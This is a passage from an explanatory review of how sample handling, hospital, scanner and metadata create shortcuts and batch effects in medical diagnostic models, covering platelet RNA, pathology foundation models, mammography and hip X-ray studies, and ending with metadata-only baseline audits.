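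In *Effects of Collection and Processing Procedures on Plasma Circulating Cell-Free DNA*, Risberg, Tsui and colleagues (2018) studied blood from 62 patients with ovarian or breast cancer. They compared tubes left for up to a week before processing with a tube from the same patient that they processed immediately. At room temperature, total DNA rose gradually and was significantly higher after 48 hours. The tumour's share was significantly lower after 96 hours, although the number of tumour fragments per millilitre stayed about the same. For example, if fresh plasma contains 1,000 fragments per millilitre and 10 of them come from the tumour, the tumour's share is 1%. If white cells then release another 1,000 fragments per millilitre, the share falls to 0.5% without any change in the tumour.

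Refrigeration slowed the rise in total DNA, and tubes with a cell-stabilizing preservative kept it steady for a week. The amount of DNA therefore depends on the tube, the temperature and the delay before processing. If a study processes patients' blood on site but receives controls' blood by courier two days later, the controls' samples will tend to contain more DNA, and a model could use that difference to identify them.

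Other measurements are less sensitive to handling. Risberg's team found no difference in background sequencing errors between tubes or delays. Large gains and losses of chromosome segments also looked similar in fresh and mailed blood, though this check covered only seven patients.

Platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot, can change within hours. *Platelet aggregates detected using quantitative phase imaging associate with COVID-19 severity* includes a small experiment with blood from nine severely ill patients and three healthy people. In fresh blood, the average percentage of platelet clumps was 8.9% for the patients and 1.7% for the healthy group. After two hours of storage, these averages rose to 22.8% and 16.0%. The average for stored healthy samples was therefore nearly twice that for fresh samples from severely ill patients.

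Preservation method and fluid type also affect these measurements. Cannon, Goar and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge2AI recommendations for AI-ready genomic data*, note that DNA is more degraded in formalin-preserved tissue than in frozen tissue, which lowers sequencing quality. According to the review *Blood-based tumor biomarkers*, storage time and repeated freezing and thawing can affect how much a laboratory recovers of RNA, the molecule that carries working copies of genetic instructions. Saliva differs from blood because it contains microbes as well as human cells. Typically about 75–95% of the DNA extracted from saliva is human, according to *Long-read sequencing of saliva collected and stablized at room temperature*.

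### An early dispute over protein patterns

Researchers argued about this problem in the early 2000s, after a study reported high accuracy for an ovarian cancer blood test. In *Use of proteomic patterns in serum to identify ovarian cancer*, Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues (2002) analyzed blood with a mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by the ratio of mass to electric charge. In a masked test set, a pattern they found in the measurements identified all 50 cancers and wrongly flagged three of 66 women without cancer.

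The group also put several datasets online. Sorace and Zhan studied one that the group had produced after the original paper, in *A data review and re-assessment of ovarian cancer serum proteomic profiling* (2003). They found that the signal at a mass-to-charge ratio of about 2.8 helped to separate cancers from controls. That ratio is far too low for a protein, so they concluded that the cancer and control samples differed for some non-biological reason.

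Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004), in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*, compared three of the datasets. Patterns that worked well in one dataset did not carry over to the others. In one dataset, even regions containing only noise distinguished cancers from controls, which suggested that the laboratory had processed the two groups differently. The original group disputed the criticism.

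### A breast cancer test based on platelets

The best-documented recent case involves platelets, which have no nucleus but do contain RNA. Some researchers believe that tumours alter this RNA, partly because platelets take up tumour RNA and partly because signals from the tumour change how platelets process their own. Platelets changed in this way are called "tumour-educated".

In *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection* (2023), Liefaard, Moore and colleagues tried to build a test for breast cancer from the RNA in blood platelets. They collected blood from 266 women with breast cancer and 212 women without symptoms at six hospitals in the Netherlands, Austria and the United States. Every hospital followed the same published protocol for isolating platelets, and one laboratory did all the RNA extraction and sequencing.

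The team trained two models on 71% of the women. One was a support vector machine with settings tuned by an automated search, and the other was an elastic net, a form of regression that discards less useful inputs. Both had an AUC of 0.85 on the remaining women. The team then tested both models on blood from 37 new patients and 36 controls of similar age, all from the Netherlands Cancer Institute in Amsterdam, one of the original six hospitals. The people processing and classifying these samples did not know who had cancer. The AUCs on the new samples were 0.55 and 0.54, close to chance.

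The new patients had earlier-stage cancers, with only 5% at stage IV compared with about a quarter of the original patients. But both models had an AUC of 0.81 for early-stage cancers in the first test, so the difference in stage cannot account for most of the fall.

The team had tried to balance patients and controls across hospitals, but too few samples were available. Their summary of the work, *Tumor-educated platelets cannot be validated for breast cancer detection*, reports that more than two-thirds of the controls came from one hospital and nearly two-thirds of the cancers from another. The VU University Medical Center in Amsterdam supplied 149 controls and six cancers, while Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston supplied 94 cancers and no controls. Among these 249 samples, classifying every Boston sample as cancer and every Amsterdam sample as a control would give an AUC of 0.97.

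The RNA also differed clearly by hospital. When plotted by overall similarity, the samples separated by hospital but not by cancer status. Averaged across genes, hospital explained 19% of the variation in gene activity and cancer status explained 14%, with 67% unexplained. The split between the first two figures is uncertain because hospital and cancer status overlapped too much for a statistical model to separate their effects cleanly.

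Genes involved in platelet activation differed strongly between the three main hospitals. The differences remained when the team compared only controls or only cancer cases, so the disease itself was not responsible. The team suspected differences in handling. The protocol let hospitals store blood for up to 48 hours before isolating platelets. The Netherlands Cancer Institute isolated them within 2 to 6 hours and used 10 mL tubes, while the VU hospital took 12 to 24 hours and used 6 mL tubes. The difference in tubes may also affect the platelets. The team could not formally test the effect of delay because some hospitals had not recorded exact processing times.

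To avoid differences between hospitals, the team retrained the elastic net using only samples from the Netherlands Cancer Institute, then tested it on samples from Boston and the VU hospital. It correctly identified all 100 cancers but also classified 146 of the 149 controls as cancer. The VU controls resembled the Institute's cancer patients more than they resembled its controls. The predicted probabilities all lay between about 0.49 and 0.58, so a different cut-off would have changed many of the classifications. But the AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, was only 0.65.

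### Why two batch corrections failed

Liefaard's team tried two methods of batch correction, a statistical adjustment meant to remove batch effects. The first, RUV ("remove unwanted variation"), estimates patterns in the data that are unrelated to the question of interest and subtracts them. To protect real signs of disease, the team did not subtract any pattern that was clearly correlated with cancer status. The second, ComBat, adjusted the measurements so that the hospitals had similar averages.

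The results for the elastic net show how differently the two methods behaved.

| Training data | Test data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Six hospitals, no batch correction | Held-back samples, same hospitals | 0.85 |
| Six hospitals, RUV | Held-back samples, same hospitals | 0.80 |
| Six hospitals, ComBat | Held-back samples, same hospitals | 0.59 |
| Six hospitals, no batch correction | New samples, Netherlands Cancer Institute | 0.54 |
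| Six hospitals, RUV | New samples, Netherlands Cancer Institute | 0.62 |
| Six hospitals, ComBat | New samples, Netherlands Cancer Institute | 0.63 |
| Netherlands Cancer Institute only | Boston and VU hospitals | 0.65 |
| Netherlands Cancer Institute only | New samples, Netherlands Cancer Institute | 0.62 |

RUV kept most of the original performance, but the samples still clustered by hospital. ComBat largely removed the clusters, but it also removed most of the performance.

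A simple example shows why neither method could work well. Suppose a gene's average activity is 10 at a hospital that supplied only cancers and 8 at a hospital that supplied only controls. The difference of 2 could come from cancer, handling or both, and the data give no way to tell how much comes from each. A method that equalizes the hospitals removes the whole difference, while one that protects anything correlated with cancer keeps it all. Real datasets are rarely this extreme, but the VU and Boston samples came close.

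The team concluded that ComBat had removed biological signal along with the hospital effect, but there may have been little biological signal to remove. RUV's advantage disappeared on the new samples, which suggests that much of its AUC of 0.80 came from recognizing hospitals. The small differences among the results on new samples mean little, because that test included only 73 women.

### The failure on new samples from the same hospital

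The last row of the table is the hardest to explain. The model was trained only on samples from the Netherlands Cancer Institute and tested on new samples from the same place, so an imbalance between hospitals could not have biased it. Yet its AUC was 0.62, and it detected only 27% of the cancers.

Changes over time are one likely cause. The hospitals collected the original samples between 2015 and 2017, and the Institute collected the new ones between 2017 and 2019. Genes involved in platelet activation again showed the most significant difference, with lower activity in the new samples than in the Institute's earlier ones. The team concluded that each new batch was effectively a new distribution, even within one hospital. They also checked for contamination by other blood cells and found signs of more white cells in the new samples, but this was not correlated with the model's errors.

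There may also have been too little cancer signal to learn from. The genes the models relied on most were not those most strongly associated with cancer, and they did not match the known biology of breast cancer. The study cannot distinguish this explanation from changes in sample handling. Either way, recruiting equal numbers of patients and controls at each hospital would not have been enough to make the test work.

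### Later platelet studies

Platelet tests for other cancers have done better. *Tumor‐educated platelets in cancer diagnostics and prognostics* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviews several, including a lung cancer test from 2023 with an AUC of 0.88 on independent samples. Kwon, Lee and colleagues attribute the difference from breast cancer partly to more consistent processing, and suggest that lung tumours may also affect platelets more strongly. However, the written rules for processing were not obviously stricter. *Tumor-educated platelet blood tests for Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer detection and management* also allowed up to 48 hours between drawing the blood and isolating the platelets.

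Kwon's team also describe a test for 18 types of cancer. Its cut-off was set to give 99% specificity in people without symptoms, but in 333 people with symptoms and no cancer, specificity was only 78%. Inflammation can activate platelets, as slow processing does, so a model may confuse cancer with other illnesses as well as with differences in handling.

White blood cells left among the platelets are another possible source of error. A white cell contains roughly 1,000 times as much RNA as a platelet, so one white cell among 1,000 platelets would supply about half of the RNA in the sample. In *The impact of leukocyte‐associated RNA retention on platelet RNA‐based cancer detection*, Sieczczyński, Pastuszak and colleagues (2026) looked for such RNA in 2,351 platelet samples from 13 institutions by scoring each sample on the activity of 132 genes typical of white cells. The collecting hospital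 and the amount of sequencing data explained 87% of the variation in the score, while age, sex, cancer status and cancer stage explained 22%.

This RNA had little effect on cancer detection. The team compared 377 samples with low scores and 377 with high scores, matched by cancer type and roughly balanced on other characteristics. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.89 on the low-scoring samples and 0.91 on the high-scoring ones, and the differences for most of the other nine model types were not statistically significant. In the full dataset, adding the score to a model raised its AUC from 0.9247 to 0.9249.

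The matched comparison is reasonable evidence that these models do not depend mainly on leftover white-cell RNA. The tiny change in the full dataset is weaker evidence, because the model could probably already derive the score from its 5,346 gene measurements. Neither result rules out other hospital effects. For the matched comparison, the team did not use separate hospitals for training and testing, and could not fully balance hospitals between the low- and high-scoring groups. Seven of the 13 authors are inventors on patents or patent applications for detecting cancer from platelet RNA.

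Kwon and colleagues point out that aggressive methods of cleaning white cells out of samples can put mechanical stress on platelets and activate them, creating changes that resemble those attributed to tumours.

### Autism findings that tracked saliva and blood

How samples are collected can also distort studies of inherited DNA, which one might expect to be the same in any sample from a person. Cannon and colleagues belong to Bridge2AI, a US National Institutes of Health program that prepares biomedical data for AI. They describe an autism project in which an AI model's preliminary findings were more closely associated with whether the DNA came from saliva or blood than with any real biology.

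The supplement to the preprint, *Bridge2AI Recommendations for AI-Ready Genomic Data* (2025), describes how two centers sequenced the genomes of people in the project to link genetic variants to 27 measures of neurological and cognitive development. Both centers used mostly blood, but they differed in their proportion of saliva samples, their mix of sequencing machines and their software for identifying variants. The first model did not include the sample source, and it linked the measures to technical artifacts, including variants found at only one center and stretches of DNA in which the same letter repeats.

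The team then built a second model that included details of the samples and sequencing. They report that it performed significantly better, filtered out the false associations and found several promising new ones. But the account gives no sample sizes or accuracy figures and describes no test on an independent group, so it illustrates the problem but does little to show that the second model solved it.

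It also leaves unclear how saliva became linked to the developmental measures. Children who could not tolerate a needle may have given saliva instead and also scored differently, or the two centers may have recruited different children.

The physical difference between blood and saliva need not be large for a model to detect it. *Long-read sequencing of saliva*, which used a different sequencing technology, found close agreement between variants identified in saliva and blood from the same donor. But a genome contains millions of variants, so a model can find many small discrepancies even when overall agreement is high.

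Providing the sample source helped here, but a cancer classifier could use the same field as a shortcut, partly because the two analyses have different purposes. Researchers looking for genetic associations want to know whether a variant still matters after they account for the sample source, so they can ignore the source's own contribution. A classifier adds that contribution to every patient's score.

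### Which collection details to record

Checking for these effects requires knowing how each sample was collected. Cannon and colleagues therefore list the information to include with genomic data. They label a field "must" if it is essential for interpreting and reusing the data, and "should" if it is valuable but may not always be available.

| Requirement | Fields |
|---|---|
| Must: sample | Storage conditions, sampling protocol, specimen type, anonymous sample ID, date and place of collection, date and place of preparation |
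| Must: sequencing | Preparation method, use of molecular tags, platform, instrument model, sequencing method, date and place |
| Must, if applicable | Clinical diagnosis, whether the tissue is normal or diseased, genome regions targeted |
| Should | Part of the body sampled, sex assigned at birth, genetic ancestry, observed traits, ID of the individual sequencing machine |

Under the 2026 version, researchers should write "not applicable" or "not collected" instead of leaving a blank in fields that are required only where applicable. This would help with problems like the one with the disease-category field in the microbiome data.

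The list, which covers DNA sequencing, would not have captured everything that mattered in the platelet study. It requires dates but not times, so a sample processed after 4 hours and one processed after 14 could have the same collection and preparation dates. For platelet tests, Kwon and colleagues recommend recording the time between drawing the blood and spinning it in a centrifuge, the force and temperature of the spin, the anticoagulant and the tube's lot number. They also recommend that laboratories measure platelet activation directly and reject samples in which more than 15–20% of platelets carry an activation marker.

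## Traces of hospital, scanner and examination type in medical images

Handling affects images as well as blood samples. To produce a digital image of a tumour, a laboratory preserves, slices, stains and scans the tissue. Each step affects the pixels, so an image can reveal which hospital it came from even without a file header.

### How a slide acquires a hospital signature

Pathologists usually examine thin slices of tissue stained with hematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colours most other material pink. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, describe why images of these slides differ between hospitals. Freezing and formalin distort tissue differently. Colour depth depends on the stain's recipe and how long the laboratory applies it. Scanners differ in calibration,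 resolution and magnification. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* adds slice thickness, scanner optics and image compression. Hospitals also treat different patients, so some of the differences between their images can be biological.

The usual remedy is colour normalization, which adjusts each image's colours to resemble those of a reference. Howard's team tested it by measuring simple colour statistics, such as the average amount of red, and texture statistics, which describe how the brightness of neighbouring pixels is related. Normalization made some of the colour statistics more alike across hospitals but had little effect on texture. This makes sense because a thicker slice or heavier compression can change an image's texture without changing its average colour. Forcing the textures to match might make the hospital harder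 to identify, but texture also carries information about the tumour.

### Identifying the hospital in The Cancer Genome Atlas

Howard's team trained a neural network to identify the hospital that had submitted each slide, using slides from over 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. The slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of more than 20,000 digital slides with clinical and genetic data from many hospitals. The network's average AUC ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer. A network that received the patients' clinical characteristics instead of the images averaged only 0.623, so recorded differences between the hospitals' patients cannot explain most of the image network's performance. The image network's average AUC stayed above 0.85 with every type of colour normalization.

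A simulation supported the idea that staining is a major cause. The team took slides from 69 breast cancer patients at one hospital and artificially altered the stain on 23 of them. A network identified the altered slides perfectly, and its AUC was still 0.934 after the images were converted to greyscale.

Many outcomes in this collection also varied by hospital, so models could use the signature as a shortcut. Tumour stage varied significantly between hospitals for all six cancers, and three-year survival without progression varied for four. Ancestry, hormone receptor status and mutations in the gene TP53 also varied between hospitals for breast cancer. In the breast cancer comparison, only two hospitals had a majority of patients whose disease progressed within three years, so recognizing those two would help a model predict progression.

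### Keeping each hospital in one fold

Researchers often evaluate a model by cross-validation. They divide the patients into groups called folds, train on all but one, test on the remaining one, and repeat until every fold has been the test set. With ordinary folds, patients from the same hospital appear in both the training and test sets. Howard's team compared this with keeping all of a hospital's patients in the same fold.

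Assigning whole hospitals to folds at random could leave one fold with very few positive cases. The team therefore used an optimization method to group hospitals so that the outcome's frequency was as even as possible across folds. For 32 of 58 outcomes, the resulting folds were as balanced as ordinary ones. Seven outcomes had substantial imbalances, all in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed.

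Keeping all of a hospital's data in the same fold lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average, though the size of the drop varied widely. Of the 56 outcomes that the models could predict with ordinary folds, 51 had a lower AUC and 20 were no longer predictable.

| Outcome | AUC, ordinary folds | AUC, each hospital in one fold |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| ALK gene fusion, squamous lung cancer | 0.678 | 0.404 |
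| Three-year progression-free survival, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Mucinous tumour type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

The AUC changed little for most outcomes with a clear basis in the tissue's appearance, such as tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cancer looks under the microscope. Chance probably contributed to some of the larger falls, because some of the genetic changes were rare, and an AUC of 0.404 is worse than guessing. The method can also hide a real biological association if it occurs at only one hospital.

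Colour normalization still helped. The best method reduced the share of outcomes that became unpredictable from 36% to 18%. Howard and colleagues recommend continuing to use it, while keeping hospitals separate in the evaluation if the outcome varies between them.

### Hospital signatures in foundation models

Many developers now start with a pathology foundation model instead of training a network from scratch for each task. A foundation model is a large network already trained on a huge collection of unlabelled slides. It converts each small patch of a slide into a list of numbers called an embedding, and developers train a simpler model on the embeddings. Because foundation models learn whatever patterns recur in slides, they can learn staining and scanner differences along with biology.

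De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them on 2,000 patches from five hospitals and five cancer types. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings and calculated a robustness index:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same hospital)

with both counts added up over all patches. If a typical patch had 30 neighbours of the same cancer type and 40 from the same hospital, R would be 0.75. Only one model, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had an index of 0.74, and a simple classifier using its embeddings identified the hospital with 99% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%.

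The team also examined the neighbours responsible for wrong classifications of breast and colon tissue. If the hospital had no influence, about 20% of these neighbours would have come from the same hospital as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest neighbours did. This is better evidence of harm than the ability to identify the hospital, because it links the hospital signature to mistakes.

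Kömen and colleagues later rescaled the index to run from 0 to 1, so the newer scores cannot be compared with those from January 2025. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that they found scores from 0.463 to 0.877 across 20 models, and that models trained on more data scored higher. Combining stain normalization with batch correction did not eliminate the loss of performance across hospitals.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found a problem with the revised index. It counts only neighbours that match a patch in diagnosis but not hospital, or in hospital but not diagnosis. In a set of breast cancer lymph-node slides, more than half of the patches had no such neighbours nearby, so the index ignored them. Grisi's team proposed a margin that covers every patch:

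margin = (H − B) / (H + B)

Here B is the average distance to the five most similar patches with the same diagnosis from other hospitals, and H is the average distance to the five most similar patches with a different diagnosis from the same hospital. A positive margin means that diagnosis influences similarity more than hospital does.

On the lymph-node slides, the typical margin was positive for 13 of 20 models and negative for the other seven. Virchow2 tied for the highest typical margin, but its margin was still zero or negative for 13% of patches, compared with 99% for Hibou-L. The hospital could still be identified from every model's embeddings with at least 91% accuracy after adjusting for group size.

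The team then trained classifiers on data where they had deliberately linked hospital to diagnosis. Models with higher margins lost less performance as the link became stronger, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets. The relationship was weaker at hospitals absent from training. The risk therefore differs greatly between models, even though all of them encode information about which hospital an image came from.

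Further training can reduce the signature. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) raised the average robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87, and average performance on other pathology tasks also improved. Before this training, Phikon-v2's embeddings of the lymph-node slides grouped by scanner. Three hospitals with the same scanner model formed one cluster, and two hospitals with different scanners each formed their own. Afterwards, the embeddings grouped mainly by whether the tissue contained cancer, although the training had included none of these hospitals. The improvement was uneven, and the older Phikon model reached an index of only 0.24 on the same slides.

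Scanning the same tissue on different machines separates the scanner's effect from differences in patients and staining. In *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) used such scans from five scanners and estimated each scanner's effect from other regions of the same slide. Their correction reduced the distance between embeddings of matching tissue by 16% to 39%.

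A change of scanner can also coincide with a large loss of accuracy. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) describes a model that predicts from a slide how the laboratory preserved the tissue. Its accuracy was 89% and 81% on slides from two types of Leica scanner, but 56% on slides from a Philips scanner and 50% on slides from a 3DHistech scanner. The slides also came from different institutions, so the scanner may not account for the whole drop. The AUC was still 0.72 on both non-Leica sets, which suggests that the model could still rank slides to some extent but that its cut-off no longer suited the scores.

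### Mammograms from two countries

The scanner, the text on the image and the reason for the examination can all leave traces in a mammogram. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, trained a cancer model on 120,112 examinations from a US institution, of which 3,467 (2.9%) showed cancer, and 16,693 from a UK database, of which 5,655 (33.9%) did. The cancer rate was about twelve times as high in the UK data because that database contained a disproportionate number of cancer cases.

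The UK supplied 12% of the training examinations but 62% of the cancers. A rule that labels every UK examination as cancer would have a sensitivity of 0.62 and a false positive rate of 0.09 on these data. By the formula for a yes/no input, its AUC would be 0.77, even though the rule uses no information about the breast.

The imbalance was even greater in the screening examinations the team used for testing, where 102 of 11,593 US examinations and 590 of 1,880 UK examinations showed cancer. The same rule would have an AUC of 0.88 on these examinations. The team's original model had an AUC of 0.945 on the combined test set, but only 0.838 on the US part and 0.892 on the UK part.

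Tsue and colleagues call this the "AUC paradox". In 77% of the pairs that determine the combined AUC, the cancer is from the UK and the non-cancer is from the US. A model that gives all UK images higher scores will rank most of these pairs correctly, even if it is worse at finding cancer within either country.

The team used four tests to look for shortcuts:

- They compared cancer rates between groups, such as US and UK examinations, to see whether a shortcut was available.
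- They compared the model's scores between groups, looking separately at cancers and non-cancers.
- They compared the AUC on cases where the shortcut gives the right answer, such as UK cancers and US non-cancers, with the AUC on cases where it gives the wrong answer.
- They trained other models to identify the group from the images, or from the cancer model's internal features.

The table shows the four suspected shortcuts. "View markers" are labels on the image that give the side of the body and the angle of the X-ray.

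| Suspected shortcut | Cancer rates in the training data | AUC for identifying it from the image | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | US screening 0.9%, UK screening 29.7% | 0.954 | Sample cancers and non-cancers equally from both sources |
| Examination type | US screening 0.9%, US diagnostic 10.2% | 0.798 | Train only on screening examinations |
| Scanner model | US screening: older 0.5%, newer 1.1% | 0.978 | None |
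| View markers | US images: with markers 1.2%, without 2.6% | Not tested | Remove everything outside the breast |

A model trained on images of the view markers alone, with all breast tissue removed, had an AUC of 0.691 on the US data and 0.542 on the UK data. The markers could therefore help predict the diagnosis, but the team removed them before training any of the main models, so the results do not show how much a full model would have relied on them.

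Balancing the two data sources raised the AUC from 0.838 to 0.861 on US screening examinations and from 0.892 to 0.918 on UK ones. The performance gap between cases where the shortcut suggested the right answer and cases where it suggested the wrong one fell from 0.367 to 0.092. But the AUC on the combined set fell from 0.945 to 0.920, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have rejected the better model. Balancing also removed only some of the source information from the cancer model's internal features, which still predicted the data source with an AUC of 0.692, down from 0.872.

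Diagnostic examinations have a higher cancer rate because they follow up a symptom or a suspicious finding. But examination type doesn't help a model predict cancer in a screening program, where every examination is a screening examination. Training without diagnostic examinations raised the AUC on US screening from 0.861 to 0.882 and left the UK result almost unchanged. It also removed 2,617 of the 3,467 US cancers from the training data, and the AUC on US diagnostic examinations fell from 0.862 to 0.809. The data source became slightly easier to identify from the model's features, which suggests that reducing one shortcut can strengthen another.

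The final model still tended to give higher scores to images from the newer scanner. On cases that favoured this shortcut, its AUC was 0.083 higher in the US data and 0.102 higher in the UK data. The team did not try to balance the scanners, because too few US cancers had been imaged on the older one.

The improvements in US screening performance are uncertain because the test set contained only 102 US cancers and the confidence intervals for the three models overlap. The smaller gap after balancing the data sources is stronger evidence that the remedy worked. All the test images came from the same two sources as the training images, so the study does not show how the models would perform elsewhere.

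### Hip fractures and hospital routine

Shortcuts can also arise without merging data from different countries. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, studied 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients. About 3% of the images showed a fracture. From the images alone, their models predicted all 19 tested patient and hospital variables better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner and 0.79 for whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority.

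The AUC for fracture was 0.78. A model that used only hospital variables known when the X-ray was taken had an AUC of 0.89. Adding the image to those variables did not improve performance.

To find out what the image model relied on, the team built several smaller test sets. Each contained the same 207 fracture images and a similar number of non-fracture images, which were matched to the fractures on more variables in each successive set.

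| Variables matched | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last result is indistinguishable from chance, with a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58. The earlier drop to 0.67 is less troubling, because a recent fall does make a fracture more likely. But a doctor who already knows about the fall may count it twice when combining it with the model's score. In a simulation, combining the image model's prediction with the patient variables as if the two were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together.

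Badgeley's team repeated the matching test on a hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. Fewer variables were available for matching, but the result suggests that a model can detect fractures without depending on these shortcuts. Image detail may partly explain why the two models differed. Badgeley's model shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and used features learned from everyday photographs, which may capture a scanner's general appearance better than a thin crack in a bone.

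### Correlated biology as a shortcut

A model can also rely on a biological feature other than the one it is supposed to detect. In a March 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Dawood, Minhas and colleagues examined this in models that predict molecular biomarkers from slides. They used samples from more than 8,000 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. These biomarkers help doctors choose treatments, and measuring them normally requires a separate laboratory test.

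The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* gives the example of BRAF, a gene that is mutated in some cancers. BRAF mutations often occur with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of DNA errors caused by faulty repair, so a model can predict a BRAF mutation by recognizing the appearance of MSI.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 tumours have MSI. Of these, 50 have a BRAF mutation, as do 45 of the other 900. A model that detects MSI perfectly and nothing else would identify 50 of the 95 tumours with a BRAF mutation and wrongly flag 50 of the 905 without one. Its AUC for BRAF would be 0.74 across all tumours, but 0.5 among only those with MSI or only those without it.

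Dawood's team similarly found that accuracy fell substantially when they tested models within subgroups, such as only tumours with MSI or only high-grade breast cancers. For some tasks, the models also added little to what a pathologist could already see. They scored just over 80%, compared with about 75% for a prediction based on tumour grade alone.

BRAF mutations and MSI can occur together at every hospital, so keeping each hospital in one fold would not reveal this problem. In Howard's study, BRAF status in colorectal cancer remained predictable with such folds. This makes a staining or scanner shortcut less likely, but it does not show that the model detected the mutation itself.

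The two kinds of shortcut also fail in different circumstances. A model that relies on a scanner signature may fail when a hospital buys new equipment, while one that relies on MSI may work well on average at a new hospital but miss BRAF mutations in patients without MSI. The two kinds can overlap, since features such as tumour stage also vary between hospitals. Dawood and colleagues conclude that current models cannot replace molecular testing, but that doctors could use them cautiously to decide which patients to test first.

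## Checking whether metadata alone predicts the diagnosis

A developer can look for many of these shortcuts before training a diagnostic model. The simplest way is to train a model on metadata alone and see how well it predicts the diagnosis. If file size and scanner are enough to identify the cancer patients, a model trained on the images may identify them the same way.

### How to run a metadata-only baseline

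The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose fields that should have no connection with the patient's health, such as image dimensions, collection site or record number.
2. Train a simple model on those fields and nothing else. Decision trees work well because they can divide a field into ranges, like the patient numbers in the 2008 KDD Cup.
3. Score the model on held-out patients, ideally the same ones used to evaluate the full model.
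4. Compare its score with the full model's, and also test a model that receives both the metadata and the clinical measurements.

Age and sex need separate treatment because they often have a real link to disease. Toufah and colleagues found that age alone predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.68 in one mammography dataset. They did not consider this a defect, but pointed out that an image model has to beat that figure before anyone can conclude that it uses the image.

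A high baseline score shows that a shortcut is available, but it doesn't show that the full model uses it. A full model that beats the baseline may still depend on the shortcut, as the one in the worked example did.

Testing the metadata and the measurements together gives clearer evidence. In Badgeley's hip-fracture study, adding the X-ray to the hospital variables did not improve the AUC, so the image gave the model no useful information beyond those variables. If adding the measurements raises the score, the gain may come from biology or from traces of the collection process that the chosen metadata fields didn't cover.

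Baseline scores can be close to perfect when the people who build a dataset also create its labels. *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (2026) gives an example from a constructed benchmark of mental-health conversations. A model sorted passages into harmful, productive and neutral with a macro-F1 of 0.9946, using only details such as the source dataset, scenario type and template family. (F1 combines how many cases of a category a model finds with how often it is right when it names that category. Macro-F1 is the average across categories, and 1 is perfect.) A model that used only single words and word pairs also scored above 0.92. The researchers conclude that how they constructed the labels left patterns in the text, and that the benchmark can help diagnose a model's weaknesses but cannot serve as clinical validation on its own.

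A low score does not rule out a shortcut. The field may have the same value for everyone, the model may be too simple to find the pattern, or the informative field may not have been tested. For instance, the median AUC of 0.612 in the microbiome studies reflects only the nine fields the team kept.

### An audit of six public mammography datasets

In November 2026, Toufah and colleagues made the baseline a rule for deciding whether to go ahead with training. They had been preparing to compare quantum and classical models on mammograms, and they expected every model would have scored close to 1.0 on one of their datasets for reasons unrelated to cancer.

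Their audit uses five checks. Four of them can stop a study.

| Check | What the model receives | When the team adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Image width, height, megapixels and aspect ratio | Before testing the Chinese Mammography Database (CMMD) |
| Texture | Four measures of sharpness and contrast, after resizing | Before testing CMMD |
| Batch | The sub-collection an image belongs to | After CMMD failed the texture check |
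| Record number | The serial number in the patient identifier | After part of CMMD had passed the geometry and texture checks |
| Single covariate | One patient characteristic, such as age | Before testing CMMD; never stops a study |

Each check used the same type of model, a set of decision trees. The team kept the default settings so that nobody could accuse them of tuning the model to make datasets fail.

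If the AUC is above 0.60, the study stops until someone has investigated the dataset. The team gives two main reasons for this threshold. First, it is well outside the usual variation: among checks that scored close to chance, the largest standard deviation across 20 random splits was about 0.022. Second, an AUC of 0.60 corresponds to a fairly small difference between the groups, so the rule should catch modest leaks. The team calls it a screening rule, not a statistical test.

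### Image dimensions that gave away the category

The clearest failure came from a Saudi dataset, KAU-BCMD. Its labels are BI-RADS categories, which radiologists use to grade mammograms. Category 1 means nothing looks abnormal, while categories 4 and 5 mean cancer is a serious possibility. The table shows the image sizes in the copy the team already had.

| Category | Images | Dimensions in pixels (number of images) |
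|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,865 | 2816 × 3584 (1,552), 1284 × 577 (237), 824 × 578 (76) |
| 4 | 102 | 467 × 578 (98), 482 × 578 (4) |
| 5 | 24 | 24 different sizes |

No suspicious image had the same dimensions as any normal one. A model given only the dimensions separated the two groups with an AUC of 1.0000. Images in both groups showed whole breasts, so the suspicious ones were not close-ups of tumours. The team suspects that someone exported or cropped the two groups separately, but has no record of how the files were made.

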